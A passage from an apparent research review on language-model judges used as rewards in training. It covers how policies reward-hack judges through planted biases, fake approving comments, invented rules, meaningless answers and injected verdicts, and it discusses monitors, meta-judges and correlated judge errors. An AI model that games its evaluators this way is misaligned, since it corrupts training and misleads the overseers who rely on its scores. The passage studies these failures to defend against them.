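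During training, the weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger judge, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. On ordinary answers before training, the weaker judge wrongly credited only about two to four times as many criteria as the stronger one. The two ratios are based on slightly different definitions of an error, but they suggest that static tests can understate how much a stronger judge helps in training.

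This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, but the two judges also differ in size and training. Both had to explain each verdict before giving it, so the weaker judge made its errors even after writing out its reasons.

Some of the errors that remained with the stronger judge may be the panel's. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The steady rate of 15 to 28% could therefore include many reasonable disagreements over borderline criteria. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

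### Planted biases and how to detect them

It is hard to tell exactly when exploitation of a real judge begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this by planting a known bias. In its test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer by a rubric. A second judge adds a fixed bonus if the answer contains a chosen feature, which could be certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers could therefore track the score with and without the bonus.

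The researchers tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health tasks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the special format in the health tasks. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely wrote those features in those two settings, which fits the idea of exposure.

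Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the feature. It began earliest for features that tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. Training reinforces these features when it rewards the good answers that contain them, before the policy has gained much from the judge's bias itself. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it in both sets of tasks.

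A general benchmark might not have revealed the damage. After training on the instruction tasks, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7% on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5.

The researchers built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training log and isn't told which bias they planted. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a feature the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. The agent found the exploit in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, and showing one of them the rewards didn't help.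 All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

These results suggest that a developer could instead use some of the judge's extra compute to compare answers from different stages of training, since some exploits, like the story policy's repeated opening line, show up only across many answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. If training is working, this gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, close to the point where the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end. Because the method uses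 the rubric as its standard, it can't detect faults in the rubric.

### Errors that more thinking can fix

More thinking is most likely to help when the judge has everything it needs to find the error but hasn't done the reasoning. In tests by Huang and colleagues, for example, a small reasoning model recognized that 45° matched a reference answer of π/4 by converting the degrees to radians. Zhou's judge also caught almost all wrong answers once it had to write its own answer first.

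Longer reasoning also seems to help against false claims about an answer. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek models that reason at length and ordinary Qwen models that write shorter explanations. The table pairs each DeepSeek model with a Qwen model from the family it was built on. At the two smaller sizes, the Qwen model is a version specialized for mathematics. Each cell gives the share of planted answers that fooled the Qwen model, then the share that fooled the DeepSeek model.

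| Parameters | Planted verdict | Bare assurance | Symbols only | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23% → 5% | 78% → 26% | 44% → 24% | 6% → 21% |
| 7 billion | 35% → 6% | 62% → 43% | 30% → 23% | 10% → 1% |
| 14 billion | 2% → 1% | 0% → 5% | 1% → 5% | 0% → 2% |
| 32 billion | 3% → 0.4% | 17% → 0.2% | 2% → 7% | 0% → 4% |

The models with longer reasoning did better at every size against planted verdicts, such as "After careful analysis: Final Decision: Yes". They did better at three of the four sizes against bare assurances, at two against symbols and at one against gibberish. This pattern makes sense if reasoning helps mainly by checking claims, since a lone symbol contains no claim to check. But DeepSeek's training changed more than the length of the reasoning. Qwen's general models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which also wrote short explanations, were less easily fooled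 by bare assurances than the DeepSeek models of the same size.

### Errors that more thinking may not fix

Thinking can make a judge more likely to accept a meaningless answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes finding the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution", and a 72-billion-parameter judge was rewarding them. The paper then tested ten meaningless answers on many judges.

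The effect of adding reasoning and a majority vote depended on the questions. When the questions covered many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance of meaningless answers fell from 51% to 5%. But on school mathematics, its acceptance rose from 88% to 96%, and a 7-billion-parameter judge's rose from 13% to 88%. A judge that sees the question may solve it, find that its own result matches the reference, and give the policy credit. Deleting the question reduced acceptance on school mathematics to less than 1% for both judges, although the researchers tested this without the reasoning and voting.

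Training removed this error much more reliably than reasoning did. The researchers took 20,000 solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, and labeled these sentences wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to answer yes or no without reasoning. It accepted 0.1% of the meaningless answers on average and agreed with GPT-4o as often as before. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which reduced acceptance from 12.6% to 1.1% on their own.

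Mistaken beliefs are harder to fix because the judge reasons from them. The gold judge that accepted the policy's invented usage rules was already at its highest reasoning effort, and Zhou's results show that judges from different model families can share blind spots. More reasoning can correct a mistaken belief only if it leads the judge to something that contradicts the belief, such as its own solution to the problem.

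The evidence on instructions hidden in answers is mixed. Longer reasoning made planted verdicts less successful in the comparison above, and it did the same for most prompt injections in the o1 experiments. But a more elaborate judging procedure made two small judges much more vulnerable to fake completions. A developer would therefore have to test the particular judge against the particular attack.

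### Errors in the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the model it started from. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 86% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

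| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

When a judge scores answers with a rubric, longer reasoning doesn't change what the rubric rewards. In the rubrics studied, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

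The ratings without the rubric aren't neutral either, because the judges were told to penalize padding and pay special attention to false statements. But the disagreement also casts doubt on some of the evidence for the stronger judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b improved from 21% to 32%, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29% and fell to 28%. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight is for including something, so some of the improvement may come from the same habit of adding material.

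The stronger judge limited the damage. In the medical run, the overall rating without the rubric fell by about 1 point with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.3 points, compared with 1.7. Removing the remaining damage would probably require changing the rubric, for instance by giving more weight to false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

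## Can a second judge check the first?

A judge that starts from a mistaken belief or a poor rubric usually repeats the mistake, no matter how long it reasons. A developer can therefore have another model, called a meta-judge, review the judge's work. The meta-judge normally reads the prompt, the answer, and the first judge's verdict and reasoning, whereas each judge in a plain vote sees only the prompt and the answer.

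*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the research on meta-judges and finds it sparse. It lists biases shared across models as an unsolved problem. Most studies test whether a meta-judge can identify judgments that match known labels, and few train a policy on a reward that a meta-judge affects.

### Discarding bad judgments before a vote

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that writes its own principles and adds up its scores over many samples, has an optional filter that Liu, Wang and colleagues call a meta reward model. The filter is a scalar model built on the same base model as the judge, Gemma-2-27B.

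The researchers trained the filter to predict whether a judgment is correct, meaning that it gives the highest score to the best answer. If the filter gives a judgment a probability p of being correct, its loss is −log p when the judgment is correct and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. Some of the training judgments came from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so they included the kinds of mistakes the filter would have to catch. The trained filter rates all the sampled judgments, and only the half it rates highest count toward the total. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

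| | 8 judgments | 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Voting after the filter | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Eight filtered judgments beat 32 unfiltered ones. Keeping only the highest-rated of 32 judgments gave a score of 71.5, so voting still helps after filtering.

The filter helped most on PPE correctness, where the judge has to identify the right answer, raising accuracy from 60.4% to 63.2%. But an ordinary scalar reward model that the researchers built on the same base model scored 66.7% without reading any judgments. Part of the filter's gain may therefore come from assessing the answers directly rather than from checking the judge's reasoning.

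Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the filter only on fixed answers. Its effect on a policy in training would depend on how often the judgments disagree. Suppose each of 32 judgments accepts or rejects an answer, the filter keeps 16, and a majority of those decides. A perfect filter can overturn a wrong acceptance only if at least 9 of the 32 judgments rejected the answer. If the filter has the same weakness as the judge and favors judgments that accepted the answer because of a trick, the trick needs to produce only 9 wrong acceptances to succeed, compared with 17 in a plain vote.

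### Selecting judgments with a panel

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) used several models as meta-judges to review GPT-4o-mini's judgments of 350 pairs of answers to questions with objectively right answers. GPT-4o-mini had chosen correctly 61.7% of the time. The meta-judges rated each judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including logical soundness and fairness. The researchers kept the judgments that scored above 4.5 and measured precision, the share of these that were right.

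| Meta-judge | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reviewing its own judgments | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after discussion | 72.6% |
| The same two, averaging separate ratings | 75.6% |
| The same two, majority vote | 77.3% |

With two meta-judges, a majority requires both to agree, so the best result came from a strict rule. Precision doesn't count the correct judgments that the panel discarded, so part of the gain may come from keeping fewer judgments. Having the models discuss their ratings worked less well than having them rate separately, and adding a third model to the discussion didn't help. The researchers observed that the models' opinions converged as they talked, which removed much of the benefit of using more than one model.

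A weak judge gained almost nothing from reviewing itself. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, and its own review raised this to 51.8%. When GPT-4o reviewed Llama's judgments instead, accuracy was 67.8%. GPT-4o could probably solve more of the problems itself, so a developer might do as well by making it the judge.

The test set is small, and its answers weren't written to fool a judge. Li, Mohamud and colleagues suggest using the selected judgments to train better judges, but they didn't try this, and they didn't train a policy.

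### Training a judge to satisfy a meta-judge

An earlier method does train both. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, had one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer requests, judge its own answers, and judge its own judgments. After some initial practice on answers that people had ranked, the model went through rounds of four steps:

1. It writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
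2. It judges every answer 11 times, reasoning before it gives a score out of 5. The average becomes the answer's score.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to each prompt form a training pair for DPO. When several answers score about equally well, the shortest one wins, because otherwise the answers grow longer every round.
4. For each prompt, the model takes the answer whose 11 scores varied most and compares the judgments of it two at a time, in both orders. The best and worst judgments form another training pair, which teaches the model to judge.

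Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so the last step can take 110 comparisons per prompt, two for each pair. The researchers ran four rounds but included this step only in the first two.

The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, the same method reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1% with the meta-judge and to 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error. A version of GPT-4 graded both benchmarks.

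The model's judging improved much less than its answers. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had already ranked, it agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after the fourth round.

When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score for answers from the original, untrained model also rose, from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. This looks like reward hacking of the meta-judge, since a judge could get its judgments chosen by giving high scores whether or not the answers deserved them. The researchers report that scores near the maximum made better answers harder to distinguish. The meta-judge also increasingly favored the judgment shown first, which they say hindered progress in the third round.

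### A policy whose reward includes a meta-judge

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) put a meta-judge directly into the reward for a policy that writes mathematical proofs. A judge lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it fails. The judge first trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored.

Because the judge was rewarded only for giving the right score, it could invent flaws in a bad proof and still earn the full reward. The researchers therefore asked mathematicians to grade the judge's lists of flaws, trained a meta-judge on those grades, and multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-judge's grade. The average grade then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-judge gave these grades, so they would also have risen if the judge had learned to exploit the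 meta-judge.

The policy had to write a proof and then a review of its own proof. If it followed the required format, its reward was

0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the policy's own score) × (meta-judge's grade for the review).

A policy can earn 0.24 by writing a worthless proof and admitting that it is worthless. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. The formula encourages honest reviews, but the meta-judge controls at most 24% of the reward. A proof that fools the judge earns 0.76 even if the meta-judge rejects the review entirely.

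The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, and their grades are much stronger evidence of real improvement than a gold judge's scores. However, the model selected its proofs through a large search, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each. The researchers also didn't train a policy without the meta-judge, so we don't know how much it contributed.

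*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) used a meta-judge's grades to train a judge of proofs, and accepted a proof only if the judge approved it all eight times. With this rule, the judge beat GPT-5.5 at judging held-out proofs, but this result again measures agreement with labels.

### The regress argument

If a judge needs a meta-judge, the meta-judge would seem to need one too. The argument has three steps:

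1. A judge's verdicts need checking because the judge makes errors that a policy can exploit.
2. A meta-judge is also a language model, and it also makes such errors.
3. Therefore the meta-judge's verdicts need checking, as do those of any model that checks them.

If this argument is right, no number of model judges is enough by itself. Its second step is hard to deny, since judging grew more generous in Meta-Rewarding. But the argument shows only that errors remain at every level, not how many. A chain of judges could still work if checking is easier than judging, if the judges make different errors, or if the chain ends in labels known to be correct.

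### Is checking easier than judging?

A second judge seems able to check the first when both are people. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 people work on 64 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Some answered a question directly. Others saw two answers and wrote a critique before choosing their own answer, others compared two critiques, and so on. The researchers ran the same procedure with language models, and the table includes Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a different set of problems that were hard for it.

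| Level | People | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 31.7% |
| Critique of two answers | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Critique of two critiques | 90.6% | 35.2% |
| One level further | 93.8% | 35.9% |

People took about 15 minutes at every level. Some of the improvement comes from pooling work, because the last person builds on what several others did. A majority vote over seven separate answers, which takes about the same total effort, reached 85.9%. Critiques of critiques therefore added about 8 points beyond voting.

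Language models gained much less, and in most of the tests their critiques were no more accurate than the original answers. Qwen's critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Critiques two levels higher did hardly better in the second case, at 1.3%. The models date from 2024 and had no special training in critique, so newer ones may do better. But the pattern suggests that a meta-judge may mostly accept a mistake shared by the judgments it reviews.

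Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This helps only when the judge has reported a flaw. If the judge objects that a proof divides by zero in step 4, the meta-judge can check that step, but if the judge reports no flaws, the meta-judge has to search the whole proof again. Checking is therefore easier than judging when the judge has wrongly rejected an answer, but not when it has wrongly accepted one, which is the kind of error that policies exploit.

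A meta-judge can still help indirectly by reducing the number of sound proofs that a strict rule rejects. In the earlier example, each check had a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and rejecting a proof after a single objection in nine checks caught 87% of the flawed proofs. If each check also has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound proof, the rule rejects 37% of the sound ones. Suppose a meta-judge confirms 90% of the real objections and 10% of the false ones, and only confirmed objections count. If all the errors are independent, the rule catches 83% of the flawed proofs and rejects only 4% of the sound ones. Shao and colleagues labeled new proofs for training in a similar way. They had the meta-judge review only the judgments that reported flaws, and counted a proof as correct if no reported flaw was confirmed.

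### How independent are judges' errors?

If each of two judges misses 10% of bad answers and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same answers, both miss 10%, and the second judge adds nothing. In general, if each judge misses a share m and their errors have correlation φ, both miss

m² + φm(1 − m).

The table applies this formula to two judges that each miss 10%, using correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. That study measured errors in choosing the better of two answers, so the last column is only an illustration.

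| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A frontier judge and an open-weight one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two from a panel of ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Two of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Identical | 1 | 10.0% |

Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Across all the frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Retraining a judge doesn't make it independent either. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

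A weaker judge of a different kind can catch more of a frontier judge's errors than a second frontier judge can. On one benchmark, the three frontier judges were wrong about 8% of the time and a group of open-weight judges about 34%. At the correlations in the table, a frontier judge and an open-weight one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two frontier judges. But if both judges had to accept an answer, the mixed pair would reject nearly 40% of the good ones.

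In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another without an answer key, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself. A meta-judge with the same mistaken belief would approve the verdict.

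Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily make the second judge more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models made nearly all of the same confident errors as one decision model. Passing cases from one type of judge to the other brought only small gains.

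This is a problem for designs that save compute by calling the second judge only in doubtful cases. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model and sent the pairs with uncertain scores to a reasoning judge. This worked better than sending the same number of pairs at random, and it improved the policies they trained. But if a trick makes the reward model give a wrong score with high confidence, the pair is never sent to the second judge.

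### Ending the chain in known labels

The regress of judges checking judges stops if the last check is a label that the policy can't influence, such as an answer key or a careful human grade. DeepSeek's filter learned from labeled preferences, and the meta-judge in DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from mathematicians' grades. Meta-Rewarding used human rankings only for initial training, and nothing corrected the judge when its scores began to rise.

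Labels collected before training cover only the answers that existed then, while the policy keeps producing new ones. Shao and colleagues therefore labeled new proofs between rounds of training and retrained the judge on them. In the last two rounds, the judge and meta-judge supplied all the new labels. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' assessments in quality checks. Without such checks, an error that the judge and meta-judge shared could have entered the labels and become harder to remove with each round.

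A small random sample of the answers that both judges accept can reveal a common exploit, if whoever grades the sample recognizes it. If 5% of those answers contain an exploit, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

### Training against both judges

When a reward depends on two judges, the policy learns whatever satisfies both. Lyu and colleagues used a measure called exposure to predict the first exploit. With a meta-judge, the false-positive rate in the exposure formula becomes the rate at which a trick gets past both judges. In this invented example, the policy writes 256 answers per step and can use two tricks.

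| | Fake approving comments | Invented usage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 2% | 0.5% |
| Fools the judge | 80% | 50% |
| Then fools the meta-judge | 5% | 90% |
| Exposure with the judge alone | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| Exposure with both | 0.2 | 0.58 |

The meta-judge nearly eliminates the trick the policy would otherwise have exploited first, but it hardly affects the invented rule, which now has the highest exposure. The policy would probably take longer to start hacking, and neither judge could detect the exploit it found.

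Zhou proves a related limit for panels. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is, then so is the panel, under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection. When an answer is so plausible that every judge is almost certain to accept it, the panel is almost certain to accept it too. In Zhou's experiment, three judges from different families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. If their verdicts had been independent, all three would still have accepted 47%, because training had made the answers more convincing to each judge separately.

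Shared errors can also make a policy withhold good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The researchers set the judges to accept only answers they were very sure of, and the judges tended to reject correct capitals of former states. For example, one judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

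A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states among the 750 training questions. After training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known when asked new questions. But when a judge wrongly accepted one false answer, the model memorized it for that question and almost nothing carried over to others. So a second judge is most useful if it corrects errors about whole categories of answers, but these judges shared those errors.

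Combining judges more selectively can help. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained policies on rubric scores and found that averaging judges did no better than using the best one. They then gave confident judges more weight and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The resulting policy beat those trained with any single judge on a medical benchmark and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with an answer key. Leaving out disputed answers removes tricks that fool only some judges, but any trick that fools all of them remains.

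A fixed meta-judge can't adapt once the policy finds such a trick, but a critic that trains along with the policy might. Kenton and colleagues trained two copies of a model to argue before a weaker judge, which decided the winner. This reduced reward hacking, which they measured as the decline during training in the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The critic is rewarded for winning, which encourages it to point out errors the judge would otherwise miss, but it can also learn to mislead the judge.

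A developer can also leave the second judge out of the reward and use it only to monitor training, so that the policy gets no reward for fooling it. This protection is incomplete, because Zhou's policy became more convincing even to judges that had no part in its training. Discarding every run that the monitor flags also selects for policies that pass it, but one decision per run exerts far less pressure than hundreds of thousands of rewards.

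## Must judge compute grow as the policy is trained harder?

A judge that works for 300 training steps may fail at 3,000, because a longer run gives the policy more chances to find an error and more updates to exploit it. A developer who relies on extra reasoning for protection might therefore have to keep increasing the judge's compute as training gets longer. Nobody seems to have measured how fast it would have to increase. The closest measurements come from studies that varied the size of scalar reward models or the amount of their training data.

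### How much a larger reward model helps

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold judge to test reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They measured optimization pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

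Two formulas fit the gain in gold score well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how much the reward model's errors lower it as the policy moves away from its starting point. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on searches of up to 60,000.

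The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) in best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a lower β, so the score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every reward model size, so a larger reward model did little for early progress and mainly delayed the decline.

Small reductions in β can greatly delay the peak in gold score. If α is 1, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the best-of-n peak from about 1,400 answers to about 200 billion, although the highest gain only doubles. In the reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training length. If α/β is 3, reducing β by 19% lets the policy train about twice as long before its gold score peaks.

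These formulas suggest that the reward model has to improve as training gets longer, but only slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold judge.

But Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold once policies can actively manipulate the reward model, which the policies they studied were too weak to do. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment that forged the end of their own answers and invented usage rules seem much closer to being able to do this.

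### How much more preference data helps

More preference data also reduced overoptimization in these experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one by treating optimization as a selection problem.

If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers beats the average by about σ√(2 log n). A policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is K can gain at most σ√(2K), which is roughly what choosing the best of e^K answers would bring. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and carry no information about the rest. The gain is therefore at most

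σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), this limit stops rising, and further optimization mostly adds risk.

The safe divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data allows only about twice the divergence.

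Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each reward model chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The experiment therefore shows that the gain from data grows slowly, but it leaves the exact formula uncertain. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

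Both studies used scalar reward models, which don't reason before scoring, so neither varied thinking time. The limit on data also assumes that all information about an answer's quality comes from the comparisons. A judge that checks arithmetic can work out verdicts that nobody labeled, so the limit applies poorly to it. The limit applies better to judging condolence letters, because reasoning can't fully replace evidence about what readers find comforting.

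### An illustration with thinking time

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. It is only an illustration, but one of its numbers has some support. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, each exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation set in. Suppose exploitation starts after 500 rewarded fakes, the judge scores 256 answers per step, and 2% of those answers are fakes. Then

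onset step = 500 / (256 × 0.02 × false-positive rate).

A false-positive rate of 50% gives onset near step 195, and 5% gives onset near step 1,950. Lyu and colleagues observed a similar relationship across 12 runs, where the onset step was almost inversely proportional to exposure, the expected number of rewarded fakes per step at the start of training.

Now suppose the judge's false-positive rate is divided by C^a when it thinks C times as long. A larger exponent a means the judge benefits more from extra thinking. To delay onset from step 195 to step T, the developer has to multiply the thinking budget by (T/195)^(1/a), as the table shows.

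| Onset postponed to | a = 1 | a = 1/2 | a = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 390 | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Step 1,950 | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Step 19,500 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

These budgets are per verdict, and a longer run also needs more verdicts. If a is 1/2, training ten times as long takes about 1,000 times as much judge compute in total.

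*Gaming the Judge* provides a rough value for *a*. Fabricated progress raised the false-positive rate by about 36 points, and eight times as much thinking cut that rise to 22. If the whole false-positive rate fell in the same proportion, *a* would be about 0.24, and doubling the length of training would require about 19 times as much thinking. In the paper, increasing thinking beyond eightfold brought little further improvement.

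That suggests the false-positive rate has a floor below which more reasoning can't push it. With a floor of 5%, exploitation in this model starts by step 1,950 however long the judge reasons. A floor is plausible wherever the judge reasons from a false premise, as Liu and colleagues' gold judge did when it treated invented rules as real.

### What the illustration leaves out

The model holds the share of fakes at 2%, but each reward makes a fake more likely to appear again. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the first patterns that the policies exploited earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate expected from the start of training. In the runs with only two planted patterns, they earned rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times the expected rate, and exploitation began after 62 to 73% of the predicted number of steps. Once fakes are common, they can take over quickly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026),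 the share of hacked answers rose from 56% to 98% in runs of 320 answers, and the share of correct ones fell from 31% to 2%.

Growth of this kind makes a lower false-positive rate less useful. If the fakes in the illustration double every 100 steps, exploitation begins near step 124 at a false-positive rate of 50% and near step 386 at 5%. Cutting the rate by a factor of ten therefore only about triples the number of steps before exploitation begins.

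However, a better judge can also stop the fakes from multiplying, because under GRPO a trick spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. If the judge accepts 20% of all answers, a trick that works 5% of the time will tend to disappear, and the onset predicted at step 1,950 won't happen. This is the best argument that judge compute doesn't have to keep growing. Once the judge has enough compute to push every trick below the threshold, longer training alone doesn't require more. On easy problems, where the threshold was high, Lyu and colleagues saw no takeover even by patterns with an expected 9.4 rewarded fakes per step.

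The threshold can move, though. If a developer gives the policy harder problems as it improves, a smaller share of answers earns a reward, so a trick that was becoming less common may start to spread. The policy may also begin to write new kinds of answers, for which the initial false-positive rates are of little use.

A short trial run may not reveal the danger. In the main runs, no pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewarded fakes per step took off within 300 steps. In the illustration, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would reward only about 0.26 fakes per step, so it would probably look safe in a 300-step test even if the fakes were slowly becoming more common.

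### Do stronger policies need stronger judges?

Training harder can also mean training a more capable policy. In the story-writing experiment, larger policies peaked earlier with a thinking judge, which suggests that they need more judge compute even in runs of the same length. But the 8-billion-parameter policy, which peaked first, also reached the highest peak of the four sizes. With an answer-only judge, it didn't peak until step 450, so policy size alone doesn't explain its early decline with the thinking judge.

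Gao and colleagues found that policy size mattered much less. Their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. However, they compared only two sizes, and they measured pressure by divergence, while Raychev and colleagues counted steps. A larger policy might exploit its judge in fewer steps but not at a lower divergence, although the 6-billion-parameter policy diverged less per step than the smaller one.

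Raychev and colleagues also varied the size of the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best answer-only judge was the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Among thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, with the policy peaking at 1,507 Elo rather than 1,451. Across all the matched runs, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges. Doubling the policy's size was associated with gains of 176 and 119 points, respectively. These figures come from only 16 runs, scored by a gold judge that may have favored the answer-only judges, but they show that a judge can be worth enlarging even when it is already bigger than the policy.

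### Dividing compute between the policy and the judge

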